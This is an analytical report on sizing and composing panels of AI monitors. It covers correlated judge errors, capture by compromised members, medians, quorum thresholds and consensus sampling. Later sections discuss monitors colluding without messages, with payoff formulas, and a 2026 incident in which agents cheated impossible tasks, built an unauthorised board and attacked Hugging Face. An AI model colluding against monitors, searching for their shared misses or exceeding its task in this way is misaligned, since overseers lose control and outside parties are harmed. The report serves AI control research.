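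Adding judges made little difference. Panels of five averaged 1.96 effective votes, so the four judges beyond the fifth together added only 0.22. Removing any one of six judges made the majority slightly more accurate. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered effective votes to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli also tried three other ways of combining the same votes. The first estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone, and the second gives more weight to judges that were accurate on items with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent prediction on any dataset. The third, which chooses weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

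People seem to err more independently than models. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the human labels and estimated that such a panel is worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three ChaosNLI datasets, about twice the models' figures. By the formula, these imply correlations of roughly 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, so human panels would also have low ceilings, of about 12, 8 and 6 votes. The comparison favours the human panel somewhat, since the correct answers come from the same people's labels.

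### Thirty-two newer judges

Kohli's judges are all models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might have done better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the same three datasets. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth on each dataset.

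Working backwards through the formula gives average correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for Kohli's judges. Part of the increase may come from the panel's make-up, because seven of the ten developers supplied three or more models each. Still, these results show no sign that progress in AI has made models' mistakes more independent.

Li and colleagues also calculated two other effective sizes for the same panels, and both are larger.

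| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Match to the spread of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first measure counts all wrong answers the same. If people split 60–30–10 over three labels, a judge that picks the second label scores no better than one that picks the third. The second measure compares the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The score is the number of randomly drawn human labels that would match the human shares as closely as the judges do. On this measure too, 32 judges already reach 94% to 96% of the estimated ceiling.

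The third measure reflects how many different ways the judges depart from the human labels. It is larger mainly because it averages squared correlations. If every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.4, the ordinary formula would give a ceiling of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the squared version 1/0.16 = 6.25. On MNLI, squaring the correlations between right-or-wrong errors raised the figure from 1.97 to 3.54, and then using deviations from the full spread of human labels raised it to about 4.2. Squaring also discards the sign of each correlation, so a panel can score well for variety even when its average opinion is far from the human one.

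The smallest figure applies to an operator who needs a pass-or-flag verdict, since a monitor can be wrong about that in only one way. With correlations between 0.39 and 0.49, the operator has little reason to seat more than 9 to 14 monitors just to offset the mistakes of sound ones. The larger figures do suggest that the judges differ in ways a majority vote doesn't use.

### From average accuracy to rare failures

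Effective votes describe a panel's typical error. An operator judging a million tasks needs to know about rare failures, which the typical error may not predict. Kaniovski points out that the jurors' accuracy and the correlation between pairs of them do not determine how often the majority is right. Two imaginary pools show how much that rate can still vary. In both, each sound monitor catches 80% of bad work, and φ is 0.35.

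- In the first pool, the monitors all react identically to 35% of tasks, and they are all wrong on a fifth of those. On the remaining tasks they err independently. A very large panel still passes 7% of bad work, and no number of extra seats reduces this.
- In the second pool, the monitors never miss anything on 58% of tasks. On the other 42%, each monitor has a 48% chance of missing the problem, independently of the others. A panel of several thousand gets almost everything right.

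Both pools have a ceiling of 2.9 effective votes. A large enough panel overcomes the shared errors in the second pool, but large panels don't help against those in the first, so the formula alone isn't enough to determine how big a panel should be.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a floor for one plausible kind of dependence. In their model, each answer depends on a bell-shaped difficulty factor that all models share, plus noise of the model's own. Let α be each model's accuracy and ρ the correlation between the underlying scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the resulting errors. With infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate is still

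**Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 the floor is 11.7%. Kohli's average error rate and correlation on MNLI correspond to ρ of about 0.59 and a floor of about 28%. The nine judges' majority was in fact wrong on 28.0% of items. The match is partly luck, as the formula is for questions with two answers and the MNLI items have three, but it suggests that nine judges had already got nearly everything that more judges of the same kind could provide.

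Compromised members raise the floor on the panel's error rate. If a fifth of a very large panel always votes to pass bad work, the majority fails whenever more than 37.5% of the sound members miss the problem, rather than 50%. In the same model, with α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this raises the floor from 11.7% to about 19%. The added failures are tasks that between 37.5% and 50% of the sound members miss.

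These floors are far too high for a safety system, and good monitors facing crude attacks would presumably do better. The case for a limit needs much less, however. Suppose sound monitors are right on every task except the common misses, which they all get wrong, and let q be the chance that a task containing bad work is a common miss. If c is the chance of capture for a panel of n seats, the chance of a wrong verdict is

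**q + (1 − q) × c.**

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The table gives the expected number of failures in a million tasks that all contain something to flag. It assumes that 20% of a large pool is compromised and that q is 1 in 10,000, about 1/500 of the rate at which all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together.

| Seats | Captured panels | Common misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
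| 11 | 11,650 | 100 | 11,750 |
| 21 | 970 | 100 | 1,070 |
| 31 | 88 | 100 | 188 |
| 43 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 71 | 0.008 | 100 | 100 |

The chance of capture falls below q at about 43 seats by the general formula, and at 31 by the exact count. Going from 43 seats to 83 takes nearly twice as many monitors and prevents about 5 out of 105 failures. If only one task in a thousand contains bad work, both kinds of failure become a thousand times rarer, but the chance of capture still falls below that of the other kind at the same panel size.

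Changing q doesn't change the advice much, because the chance of capture falls so quickly as seats are added. By the exact count, the crossing comes at 13 seats if q is 1 in 100 and at 51 seats if it is 1 in a million. Changing f matters far more. If f is 0.4 and q is 1 in 10,000, the crossing comes at about 450 seats by the general formula, so an operator who fears that many compromised members still has good reason to enlarge the panel.

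Common misses have a larger effect on the failure allowance. With q at 1 in 10,000, an operator who accepts a 1% chance of any failure uses up the allowance after about 100 tasks with something to flag, whatever the size of the panel. To stay within it for a million such tasks, q could be at most 1 in 100 million. If q remained at 1 in 10,000, an operator could satisfy the sampling bound with 83 monitors and still expect 100 failures over the million tasks.

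### Why the votes don't reveal q

An operator can't estimate q from the panel's own record. Afrin and Shihab prove this for judges that give numerical scores. If some answers are worse than they look, by an amount that every judge overlooks equally, the scores are exactly the same as if the answers were good and the judges accurate. Disagreement between judges gives information only about the errors they don't share. To detect shared errors, the operator needs an outside measure of quality, such as planted test cases or a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

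Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that a panel that is entirely wrong looks the same as one that is entirely right, and that correlated errors can make entirely wrong panels more common than they would be if errors were independent. They also calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers end up on each side about 61% of the time. If a large panel rarely splits like this, either its tasks are easy or its members share errors. The operator can use the voting record to notice this pattern, but not to identify which verdicts were wrong.

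The value of q is also not constant, because an agent can search for work that gets through. Afrin and Shihab analyse a generator that produces K answers and keeps the one that a panel of judges scores highest. On average, the panel overrates the winner by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant bias, where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. With 1,000 attempts, this bound is about 3.7 standard deviations. Adding judges reduces v only until the error they share is all that remains. A misaligned agent that could test its work against copies of the monitors would be running the same kind of search, and it would find the misses that the monitors share.

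### How well the evidence carries over to monitoring

The items are the weakest part of this evidence. Kohli sampled language puzzles on which people often disagree. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and only 5 were in the third on which they agreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer on those 51 items. Many of these "errors" are minority readings of an ambiguous sentence, which is very different from failing to notice that an agent has deleted a log file.

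Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the right choice is fixed in advance, they were worth 1.99. Li and colleagues got a similar result, 1.68 effective votes, from a different panel of 32 judges deciding whether online comments were toxic. The low number of effective votes therefore looks fairly general across classification tasks. The rate of common misses is much less certain, and the 5 in 334 on clear items can't be used to estimate q on sabotage. Kohli expects that correlations may differ in code review, which is closer to what monitors do. Li and colleagues warn that their effective sizes don't bound the error of a majority vote.

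Kohli's finding that one good judge matches or beats the panel is of limited use to an operator, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A judge picked at random from the nine would have been right on 67.5% of MNLI items, 4.5 points less than the panel. A single judge would also be a poor defence in a pool with compromised members, because a compromised judge could decide the verdict alone.

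The argument from shared mistakes also has a gap. The majority of Kohli's panel was wrong on 280 MNLI items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 51 of them. On the other 229, about four-fifths of the failures, at least one judge was right but was outvoted. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have corrected those verdicts, and Kohli's reweighting of the votes did not correct them either. A different choice of members, or a rule for considering a lone dissenter's reasons, might still correct some of them.

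## The view that panels should be composed and counted better, not enlarged

Supporters of a third view think an operator doesn't need a larger panel to fix many of the verdicts in which a correct monitor is outvoted. The operator can choose monitors whose mistakes overlap less, or change how it combines their votes. Both methods require information that a plain lottery doesn't, such as which monitors fail together or how often the uncompromised ones err.

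### Choosing members that fail differently

The obvious way to compose a small panel is to test every model and pick the top scorers. Li and colleagues compared that panel with every alternative by scoring all 201,376 panels of five and all 3,365,856 panels of seven that their 32 judges can form. They used four sets of 1,000 items (the three language datasets and the online comments). For each panel they calculated how often the majority was right and how varied the members' departures from the human labels were, measuring variety by the most generous of their three effective sizes.

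In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, some other panel beat the panel of top-scoring models on both measures. A panel drawn at random would also have been more varied than the top scorers more than half the time. The best models tend to give the same answers. On MNLI, the five best together were right on 73.3% of items, and the seven best on 72.2%.

An operator can find a better panel without searching millions of them. Li and colleagues started with a panel of the top scorers and tried every swap of one or two members, which covers less than 2% of the possible panels. They chose the most varied panel that was still more accurate than the original. Variety rose by between 25% and 56%, and accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. The removed models ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy and their replacements between 15th and last, but the replacements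 improved the panel because their errors overlapped less with those of the remaining members.

For an operator who needs a pass-or-flag verdict, accuracy matters more than variety. When Li and colleagues chose the most accurate panel within two exchanges, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Kohli estimated that shared errors lowered the score of a nine-judge panel on MNLI by 22 points, so choosing members well seems to recover only a small part of the loss.

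Even these gains are probably too high, because Li and colleagues scored the panels on the same items they used to choose them. A gain of 0.1 points is one item in a thousand, and a search through several thousand panels could easily find a gain that small by chance. The gains in variety are much larger and less likely to be due to chance, and they recurred when the researchers replaced six judges and used the full datasets.

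### A lottery among better panels

An operator that seats the single best panel for every task is no longer choosing at random, so a saboteur can find out which monitors it faces. The operator could instead draw at random from a list of good panels. Li and colleagues' search would supply such a list, since between 85 and 4,258 of the panels within two exchanges beat the top scorers on both measures.

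That lottery is much narrower than it looks, because every five-seat panel on the list includes at least three of the same five models. On average, each of those five would sit on at least 60% of panels, compared with 16% in a plain lottery over 32 models. Whether this is dangerous depends on which models they are. Suppose 6 of the 32 models are compromised, and the operator draws from all the panels that contain three of the top five and two others.

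| Draw of five seats from 32 models, 6 compromised | Captured panels |
|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 3.4% |
| Two exchanges, none of the top five compromised | 0 |
| Two exchanges, one of the top five compromised | 1.7% |
| Two exchanges, three of the top five compromised | 23% |

If test scores were unrelated to trustworthiness, the five top-scoring models would include about one compromised model on average, and choosing by merit would do little harm. But a compromised model could get onto the panel by behaving well in tests, and this danger is the basis of Bagg's argument for sortition.

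A gentler method keeps the lottery but draws more members from the groups that seem more reliable. *Hierarchical Functionality-Oriented Layer-2 Scaling for Decentralized Resource Markets* (Najdo and Almashaqbeh, 2025) describes one for blockchain markets that trade services such as file storage. Each computer that helps keep the ledger gets a score, which rises with the resources it has committed and its record of taking part in committee decisions, and falls with every dispute it loses. The system ranks the computers by score, divides them into classes of equal size, and draws a set number at random from each class. In the paper's example, a critical committee of six takes four members from the upper class and two from the lower, while a less critical one takes three from each.

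Suppose a large pool of monitors has two classes of equal size, and 20% of the whole pool is compromised. The operator needs a panel of 21 and fills 14 of the seats from the upper class.

| Compromised in upper class | Compromised in lower class | Captured panels per million draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 970 |
| 10% | 30% | about 100 |
| 30% | 10% | about 2,770 |

When the ranking is right, weighting the draw makes capture almost ten times rarer without adding seats. If the ranking carries no information, weighting has no effect. If the compromised members are concentrated in the upper class, weighting makes capture nearly three times as common as in a plain draw. The operator therefore needs to know that the upper class is not the more compromised one, but not the exact share of compromised members in each class.

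Najdo and Almashaqbeh have reason to believe this about their computers, because owners with a lot invested in the market lose more if it fails, and because new identities start in the lowest class, so an attacker can't climb quickly by creating many of them. A language model has no investment to lose, and a compromised monitor can build up a perfect record by doing its job until it has a reason to misbehave. Of the three parts of the score, lost disputes carry over best to monitors, where the equivalent is a verdict that later turned out to be wrong. A score based on wrong verdicts would lower the rank of careless but uncompromised monitors and of compromised ones that have already misbehaved, but not of compromised ones that haven't yet done so.

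### Why an average is easy to move

Some monitors give a suspicion score instead of a vote, and the simplest way to combine scores is to average them. Suppose five monitors score an item from 0 to 10, and the operator stops any item whose combined score is 6 or more. Five sound monitors give 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The table shows the effect of replacing the monitors that gave a 7 with compromised ones.

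| Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 0, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.6 | 7 |
| −1,000, 6, 7, 7, 8 | −194.4 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 6, 7, 8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 6, 8 | 2.8 | 0 |

If the operator uses the mean score, a single compromised member can get the work passed. Adding seats doesn't prevent this if scores have no limits, because a compromised member can shift the mean of n scores by any amount if it moves its own score n times as far. The median is the middle score, so an absurdly low score affects it no more than any other low score. As long as fewer than half the scores are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest sound scores. Statisticians therefore say that the median has a *breakdown point* of one half.

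*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies this idea to the panels of Verga and colleagues. Each judge scores an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so the judge's scores form a point in several dimensions. *ROPOLL* replaces the mean of these points with their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The geometric median also has a breakdown point of one half.

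The geometric median can also reduce the influence of unusual combinations of scores, which separate medians for each quality would miss. If the right scores are 2.5 and 2.5 on two scales from 0 to 5, a judge that gives 0 and 5 is within the normal range on each scale. But that pair of scores is far from the other judges' pairs, so it has less influence on the result.

The experiment used 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and three sets of answers that already had reference scores. Acharya and colleagues formed four committees of three judges. They randomly replaced up to half of the individual scores with false ones and measured the typical distance between the combined score and the reference.

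- **Random extremes.** They set each quality to the top or bottom of its scale at random in 30% of scores. On the HelpSteer 2 dataset, a committee with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge, Mistral-Large-3, had 1.55 under the same corruption.
- **Zeros or mirror images of the true scores.** The two methods stayed within about 0.3 of each other.
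- **Wild values far outside the scale.** With 40% of scores replaced, the typical error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median.
- **No false scores.** The geometric median was at most 6.4% worse than the mean.

The contrast on wild values is the largest but matters least. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so a typical error of 9.2 is useless too, and a simple range check would remove the wild values before the scores are combined. The 19% improvement on random extremes better shows what the method adds, because all of those false scores are within the allowed range.

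A breakdown point of one half means that a panel of three judges can tolerate one false score but not two. When 30% of scores are false at random, about 22% of items have at least two false scores. Colluding monitors would wait for a panel on which they held two seats rather than give false scores at random.

Taking the median changes nothing for pass-or-flag votes, because if a pass is 0 and a flag is 1, the median of an odd number of votes is the majority verdict. An operator that averages suspicion scores should switch to a median, but one that counts votes by majority already has the same protection. A median also can't correct errors that most members share. The judges' scores had average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 on the three datasets, and Acharya and colleagues found little benefit from a fourth judge.

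### How many approvals to require

A majority is only one possible threshold, and the best one depends on how many mistakes the sound members make in each direction. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, work this out for panels of AI models that approve changes to computer infrastructure, such as giving an account new permissions. They make separate allowances for three kinds of trouble on a panel of n seats:

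- k is the largest number of compromised members. They can approve bad work and refuse to approve good work.
- e is the largest number of sound members that approve the same piece of bad work.
- u is the largest number of sound members whose approval of good work never arrives, because they reject it, abstain, run out of time or return something unusable.

The limits e and u hold only with a stated probability, which the operator chooses. Let a be the number of approvals that work needs in order to pass. Bad work can collect at most k + e approvals, and good work can count on at least n − k − u. The threshold therefore has to satisfy

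**k + e < a ≤ n − k − u.**

A value of a that does this exists only if the panel has more than 2k + e + u seats. For networks in which a compromised member could sign two conflicting approvals, He and Yu also require a to exceed (n + k)/2. An operator that collects every vote in one place can omit this condition.

| Seats n | Compromised k | Wrong approvals e | Missing approvals u | Thresholds that work |
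|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 13 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | none |

The first two rows use the pool of twenty monitors with four compromised. Nine seats make capture impossible, but only if the sound members make no mistakes. In the worst draw, a single sound member that approves bad work gives the compromised members the fifth vote they need. Allowing for two mistakes in each direction takes 13 seats, provided that the four extra members don't make further mistakes.

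The last two rows use invented numbers from He and Yu's illustration. Both panels have seven seats and one compromised member. A panel of seven copies of one model might have five sound members approve the same bad change, and then no threshold works. A panel mixed from three model families might have only two, and then a threshold of 5 meets all three conditions. If variety does reduce e, a small mixed panel can have a workable threshold where a uniform panel of the same size has none.

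The formula also covers the common miss, in which every sound member approves the same bad work. In that case e equals n − k, and the threshold would have to exceed the number of seats. He and Yu prove that if copies of one model fill enough seats to meet the threshold, the chance of approving bad work is at least the chance that those copies all fail together, and adding more copies cannot lower it.

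Measuring e is the hard part. He and Yu propose testing whole panels on tasks with known answers and repeating the tests whenever a model, prompt or tool changes, with a typical limit of 30 days. They warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim about one-in-a-million failures. An operator would need about three million independent bad tasks without a single failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of any failure across a million bad tasks was below 1% would require a hundred times as many. Tests of a realistic size can reveal a badly wrong threshold, but they can't confirm that a threshold is right for a very long deployment.

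### Correlation limits and vetoes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a companion paper, combines several of these ideas in a system where a panel of AI validators must approve every infrastructure change. Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and its vote counts for more if its past record is good. The system first estimates how much damage a change could do, and riskier changes get larger panels and need more weighted approval.

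The system also limits how alike the panel's members may be. Before seating two validators together, it checks how strongly their past failures correlated on that kind of task. The permitted correlation falls as the risk rises. If no panel can meet the limit, the system rejects the change or passes it to a higher level of review.

The correlation limit applies to each pair of validators, which makes it easy to enforce but hard to set accurately. He and Yu estimated the correlations from 100 test scenarios across three kinds of task. A validator that fails about as often as their single-model baseline would have only around ten failures in total, and perhaps three or four per kind of task. Two validators could look independent just because they had too few failures to compare.

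He and Yu tested the system on 400 further scenarios, using panels of two, four or seven members, and ran each scenario five times. The scenarios included 120 with dangerous changes, such as deleting the only working backup of a database.

| Arrangement | Dangerous changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
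| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Without the diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Same generic role for every member | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The vetoes are most relevant to the lone dissenters in Kohli's data. In this system, a member with a critical role can block a change by itself if it rejects the change with high confidence. Removing that power raised approvals of dangerous changes from 0.3% to 3.7%, while rejections of safe changes fell by only half a percentage point. Here, at least, members that would have been outvoted were often right.

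None of these validators was trying to sabotage the result, though. A compromised member in a critical role could use its veto to block any change, or never use it at all. The operator can limit the damage by giving each critical role to two or more members, but this causes more false alarms.

The comparison with copies of one model exaggerates the benefit of variety. The panel of copies used a compact, fast model in every seat, while the full system could also use two frontier models, so part of the gap between 21.0% and 0.3% may come from better members. The roles also fit the scenarios closely. One of the six was a backup and recovery reviewer, which would naturally look for deleted backups. Real sabotage might not match any reviewer's role so well.

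Even the best result is far above the failure rates that very long deployments need. If 0.3% held for a million dangerous changes, 3,000 would get through. With only 120 dangerous scenarios, the test can't show whether a stricter version would do much better. In He and Yu's simulations, the full system approved 0.1% of dangerous changes when members' failures were independent, 0.8% when the correlation between failures was 0.5, and 8.4% when members always failed together.

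The system also makes little use of random selection. It ranks the eligible validators by their record, how much variety they add and which critical roles remain open, and uses a random-looking number only to break ties. It calculates that number from the proposed change and a public counter, so the gate can repeat the selection and check it. This stops anyone from swapping in a friendlier panel afterwards. But an agent that could read the register of validators could work out its panel before submitting a change.

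### Refusing when members disagree

A panel can also decline to give a verdict. The simplest rule is to accept only unanimous decisions and send everything else to people. With Kohli's nine judges, this rule would send 68% of the MNLI items to people, and about one in eleven of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

*Consensus sampling*, which Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir proposed in 2025, also uses disagreement, but the panel's members write the answer themselves instead of judging someone else's. It is meant for harms that no inspector could see, such as a hidden message in an ordinary-looking text. It needs access to the probability that each model gives to any possible answer.

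The operator chooses a number s, which should be no larger than the number of models it believes to be safe. It doesn't have to know which ones they are. The method then works in rounds:

1. It picks one of the models at random and has that model write an answer. The chance that a particular answer comes up is the average of the probabilities that all the models give it.
2. It looks up those probabilities, averages the s lowest, and divides the result by the average over all the models. It accepts the answer with that probability.
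3. If it doesn't accept the answer, it starts another round. After R rounds without success, it refuses to answer.

Multiplying the chances in the first two steps shows why this is safe. The average over all the models cancels, so the chance that a round produces a given answer is just the average of its s lowest probabilities. That can't be larger than the average over any other s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all harmful answers gives the guarantee: **the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.**

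Suppose 4 of 20 models are compromised and always insert a hidden message that the other 16 would never write. With s = 16, the 16 lowest probabilities that the models assign to any answer containing that message are all zero, so the method never accepts such an answer. This works even if no monitor can recognise the message, in which case a majority vote among monitors would not protect against it.

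The method's drawback is that it refuses to answer when none of its R rounds produces an accepted answer. If v is the chance that a single round produces one, which is high when the models tend to give the same answers, the chance of refusal is (1 − v)^R. When v is 10%, ten rounds leave a 35% chance of refusal, and 44 rounds reduce it to 1%. But each added round also raises the limit on risk. If the safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing something harmful, 44 rounds raise the limit to 44 in a million.

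Over a million tasks, this guarantee would allow up to 44 harmful answers on average. It also depends on the safe models not sharing the same rare faults, because the method readily accepts a harmful answer that all of them would write. Models agree most easily on short answers with few good alternatives. Two safe models asked to write a long program will almost never produce the same text, so v is close to zero and the method would refuse nearly every time.

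## The view that capable AI monitors would act together whatever panel is drawn

So far we have assumed that the number of compromised monitors, K, is fixed before the draw. On the fourth view, capable AI monitors that looked sound would join the compromised ones once they saw an opportunity. Consensus sampling with s = 16 needs 16 safe models out of 20, and a panel of nine is secure against four compromised members, but neither protection holds if monitors join in this way.

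The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known source of this worry. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises it as the concern that having many equally powerful AGIs with different goals would not keep people safe, because they might cooperate closely enough to function as one. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

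*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares having AIs oversee each other to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to pay anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

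According to the page, each extra AI also adds ways to fail. A monitor has to be smart enough to see through the tricks of the AI it watches, but an AI that smart might itself betray the operator. The pressure to collude would be greatest just before people obtained a superintelligence that reliably served them, since that would be misaligned AIs' last chance at power. If that is right, a panel's clean record over a million routine tasks is weak evidence of how it would vote at that point.

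### How monitors could collude without exchanging messages

The argument has three steps.

1. **Shared interest.** The monitors don't need the same goals, as long as each prefers the outcome in which the bad work passes. Two AIs with different plans for the world's resources could both do better by dividing them than by staying under human control. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, a companion page on the same site, suggests that they might jointly build a successor to represent their combined goals. The shared interest disappears only if one AI's gain is always the other's loss.
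2. **Recognising allies.** Each monitor has to estimate how likely the others are to join.
3. **Conditional cooperation.** Each monitor votes to pass the bad work if it expects enough of the others to do the same. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains how this could work without any contact. Some ways of reasoning are better than others, so superintelligent AIs would independently arrive at the same ones. Each could then predict the others by looking at its own conclusions.

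A simple calculation shows what the third step requires. Suppose a monitor gains G if the bad work passes, loses L if it votes to pass the work and the panel flags it anyway, and earns a reward R for flagging it honestly. If p is the chance that collusion succeeds when it joins, joining pays when

**p > (L + R)/(L + G).**

With a prize of G = 10, a penalty of L = 4 and a reward of R = 1, the monitor needs a 36% chance of success. If the prize rises to G = 100, it needs less than 5%. The operator can raise the penalty and the reward, but the sceptics think the prize for a capable AI would eventually be far larger than anything people could offer.

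The chance of success also depends on panel size. The table gives p under majority voting, assuming each of the other members joins independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each other member joins | 3 seats | 9 seats | 21 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 64% | 41% | 24% |
| 60% | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 80% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

A larger panel makes collusion look hopeless to monitors that expect few allies, but safer to monitors that expect many. These expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a monitor that expects the others to join has more reason to join too. The same 21 monitors could therefore settle on honest voting or on collusion. Copies of one model, however, are likely to reach the same decision, and a copy that knows this can expect the others to choose as it does.

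### What this does to panel size

Suppose 20% of a large pool is compromised from the start, and each sound member joins with probability r. The share voting for the wrong outcome rises from f to f + (1 − f)r. For a million tasks and a 1% failure allowance, the general formula gives these panel sizes:

| Chance r that a sound member joins | Effective compromised share | Seats needed |
|---|---|---|
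| 0 | 20% | 83 |
| 10% | 28% | 173 |
| 25% | 40% | 903 |
| 37.5% or more | 50% or more | no size works |

The table assumes that sound members decide independently. If they all tend to join on the same tasks, every panel fails on those tasks, just as it does on a common miss.

For small pools, a panel of 2K + 1 members is guaranteed to be secure only if K includes every monitor that would join a plot, not just those that would start one.

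### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler (2019) disputed that collusion is inevitable. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he proposed organising advanced AI as many specialised services, he argued that collusion can be robust or fragile, depending on conditions that the people building the system largely control. AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the report's section on collusion.

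| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | few | many |
| Effect of a refusal | partial collusion still works | collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Likeness | shared histories and goals | different histories, opposing goals |
| Communication | free contact between any pair | a few limited channels |
| Decisions | repeated and visible | single, with little visible |
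| Knowledge of these conditions | common to all | not shared |

Drexler thinks the right-hand column describes good engineering anyway. An operator that wants reliable answers would naturally use several different systems to propose them and others to criticise them, and would limit which systems can communicate. He concludes that people could safely use superintelligent systems they don't trust individually.

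He can accept that such systems might want to collude, because he argues mainly against the second and third steps. A monitor can't count on its colleagues if it knows little about them and knows that some have the job of exposing it. He would also weaken the first step by giving the systems opposing goals. The sceptics doubt that these measures would last. Rewards for exposing a plot work only while people control the rewards, and cutting communication between AIs doesn't help if they can predict one another by reasoning alone.

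Drexler also claims less than the sceptics do. He needs only some workable arrangement to exist, whereas they expect the arrangements that people actually build to fail. His section is also about systems that answer questions. A monitor that reads one transcript and returns one verdict is close to such a system, but an investigative agent with tools and a memory is much less like one.

Majority voting gives up part of the protection Drexler describes, because collusion succeeds with just over half the votes. He stresses arrangements in which any one critic might disrupt a plot, which is closer to the any-flag rule. If each of the other members independently joins a colluding monitor with probability 80%, collusion on a panel of 21 has a 99.9% chance of success under majority voting but only a 1.2% chance if any single flag stops the work. For an operator who accepts Drexler's argument, the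 decision rule can therefore matter more than the number of seats. The any-flag rule still blocks more good work than majority voting, and it gives no protection if all the members are copies that decide alike.

### The incident of July 2026

The best evidence on whether AI agents cooperate without permission comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. The full report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

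OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 30% to 40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found a message board that other agents had set up without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board during the attack.

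The agents did have a shared interest. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

They also quickly accepted one another as allies, often taking on work for the group without considering whether it would help their own task. Some began to worry about impostors only later, and started signing messages to prove who had sent them. Their cooperation sometimes depended on what others were doing. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

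Some agents cooperated more than the payoff calculation above predicts. They ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the results, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, calls this a culture of emergent cooperation and worries that AI systems coordinate better and faster than people do.

People disagree about why the agents cooperated. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) writes that they behaved roughly as functional decision theory would predict for intelligent agents that think alike. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. This explanation would support the sceptics' third step.

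Training is a simpler explanation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI believes the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained models to work under the direction of other agents. A trained habit could still compromise a panel, but a developer has a better chance of removing it than a strategy that every capable AI would discover for itself.

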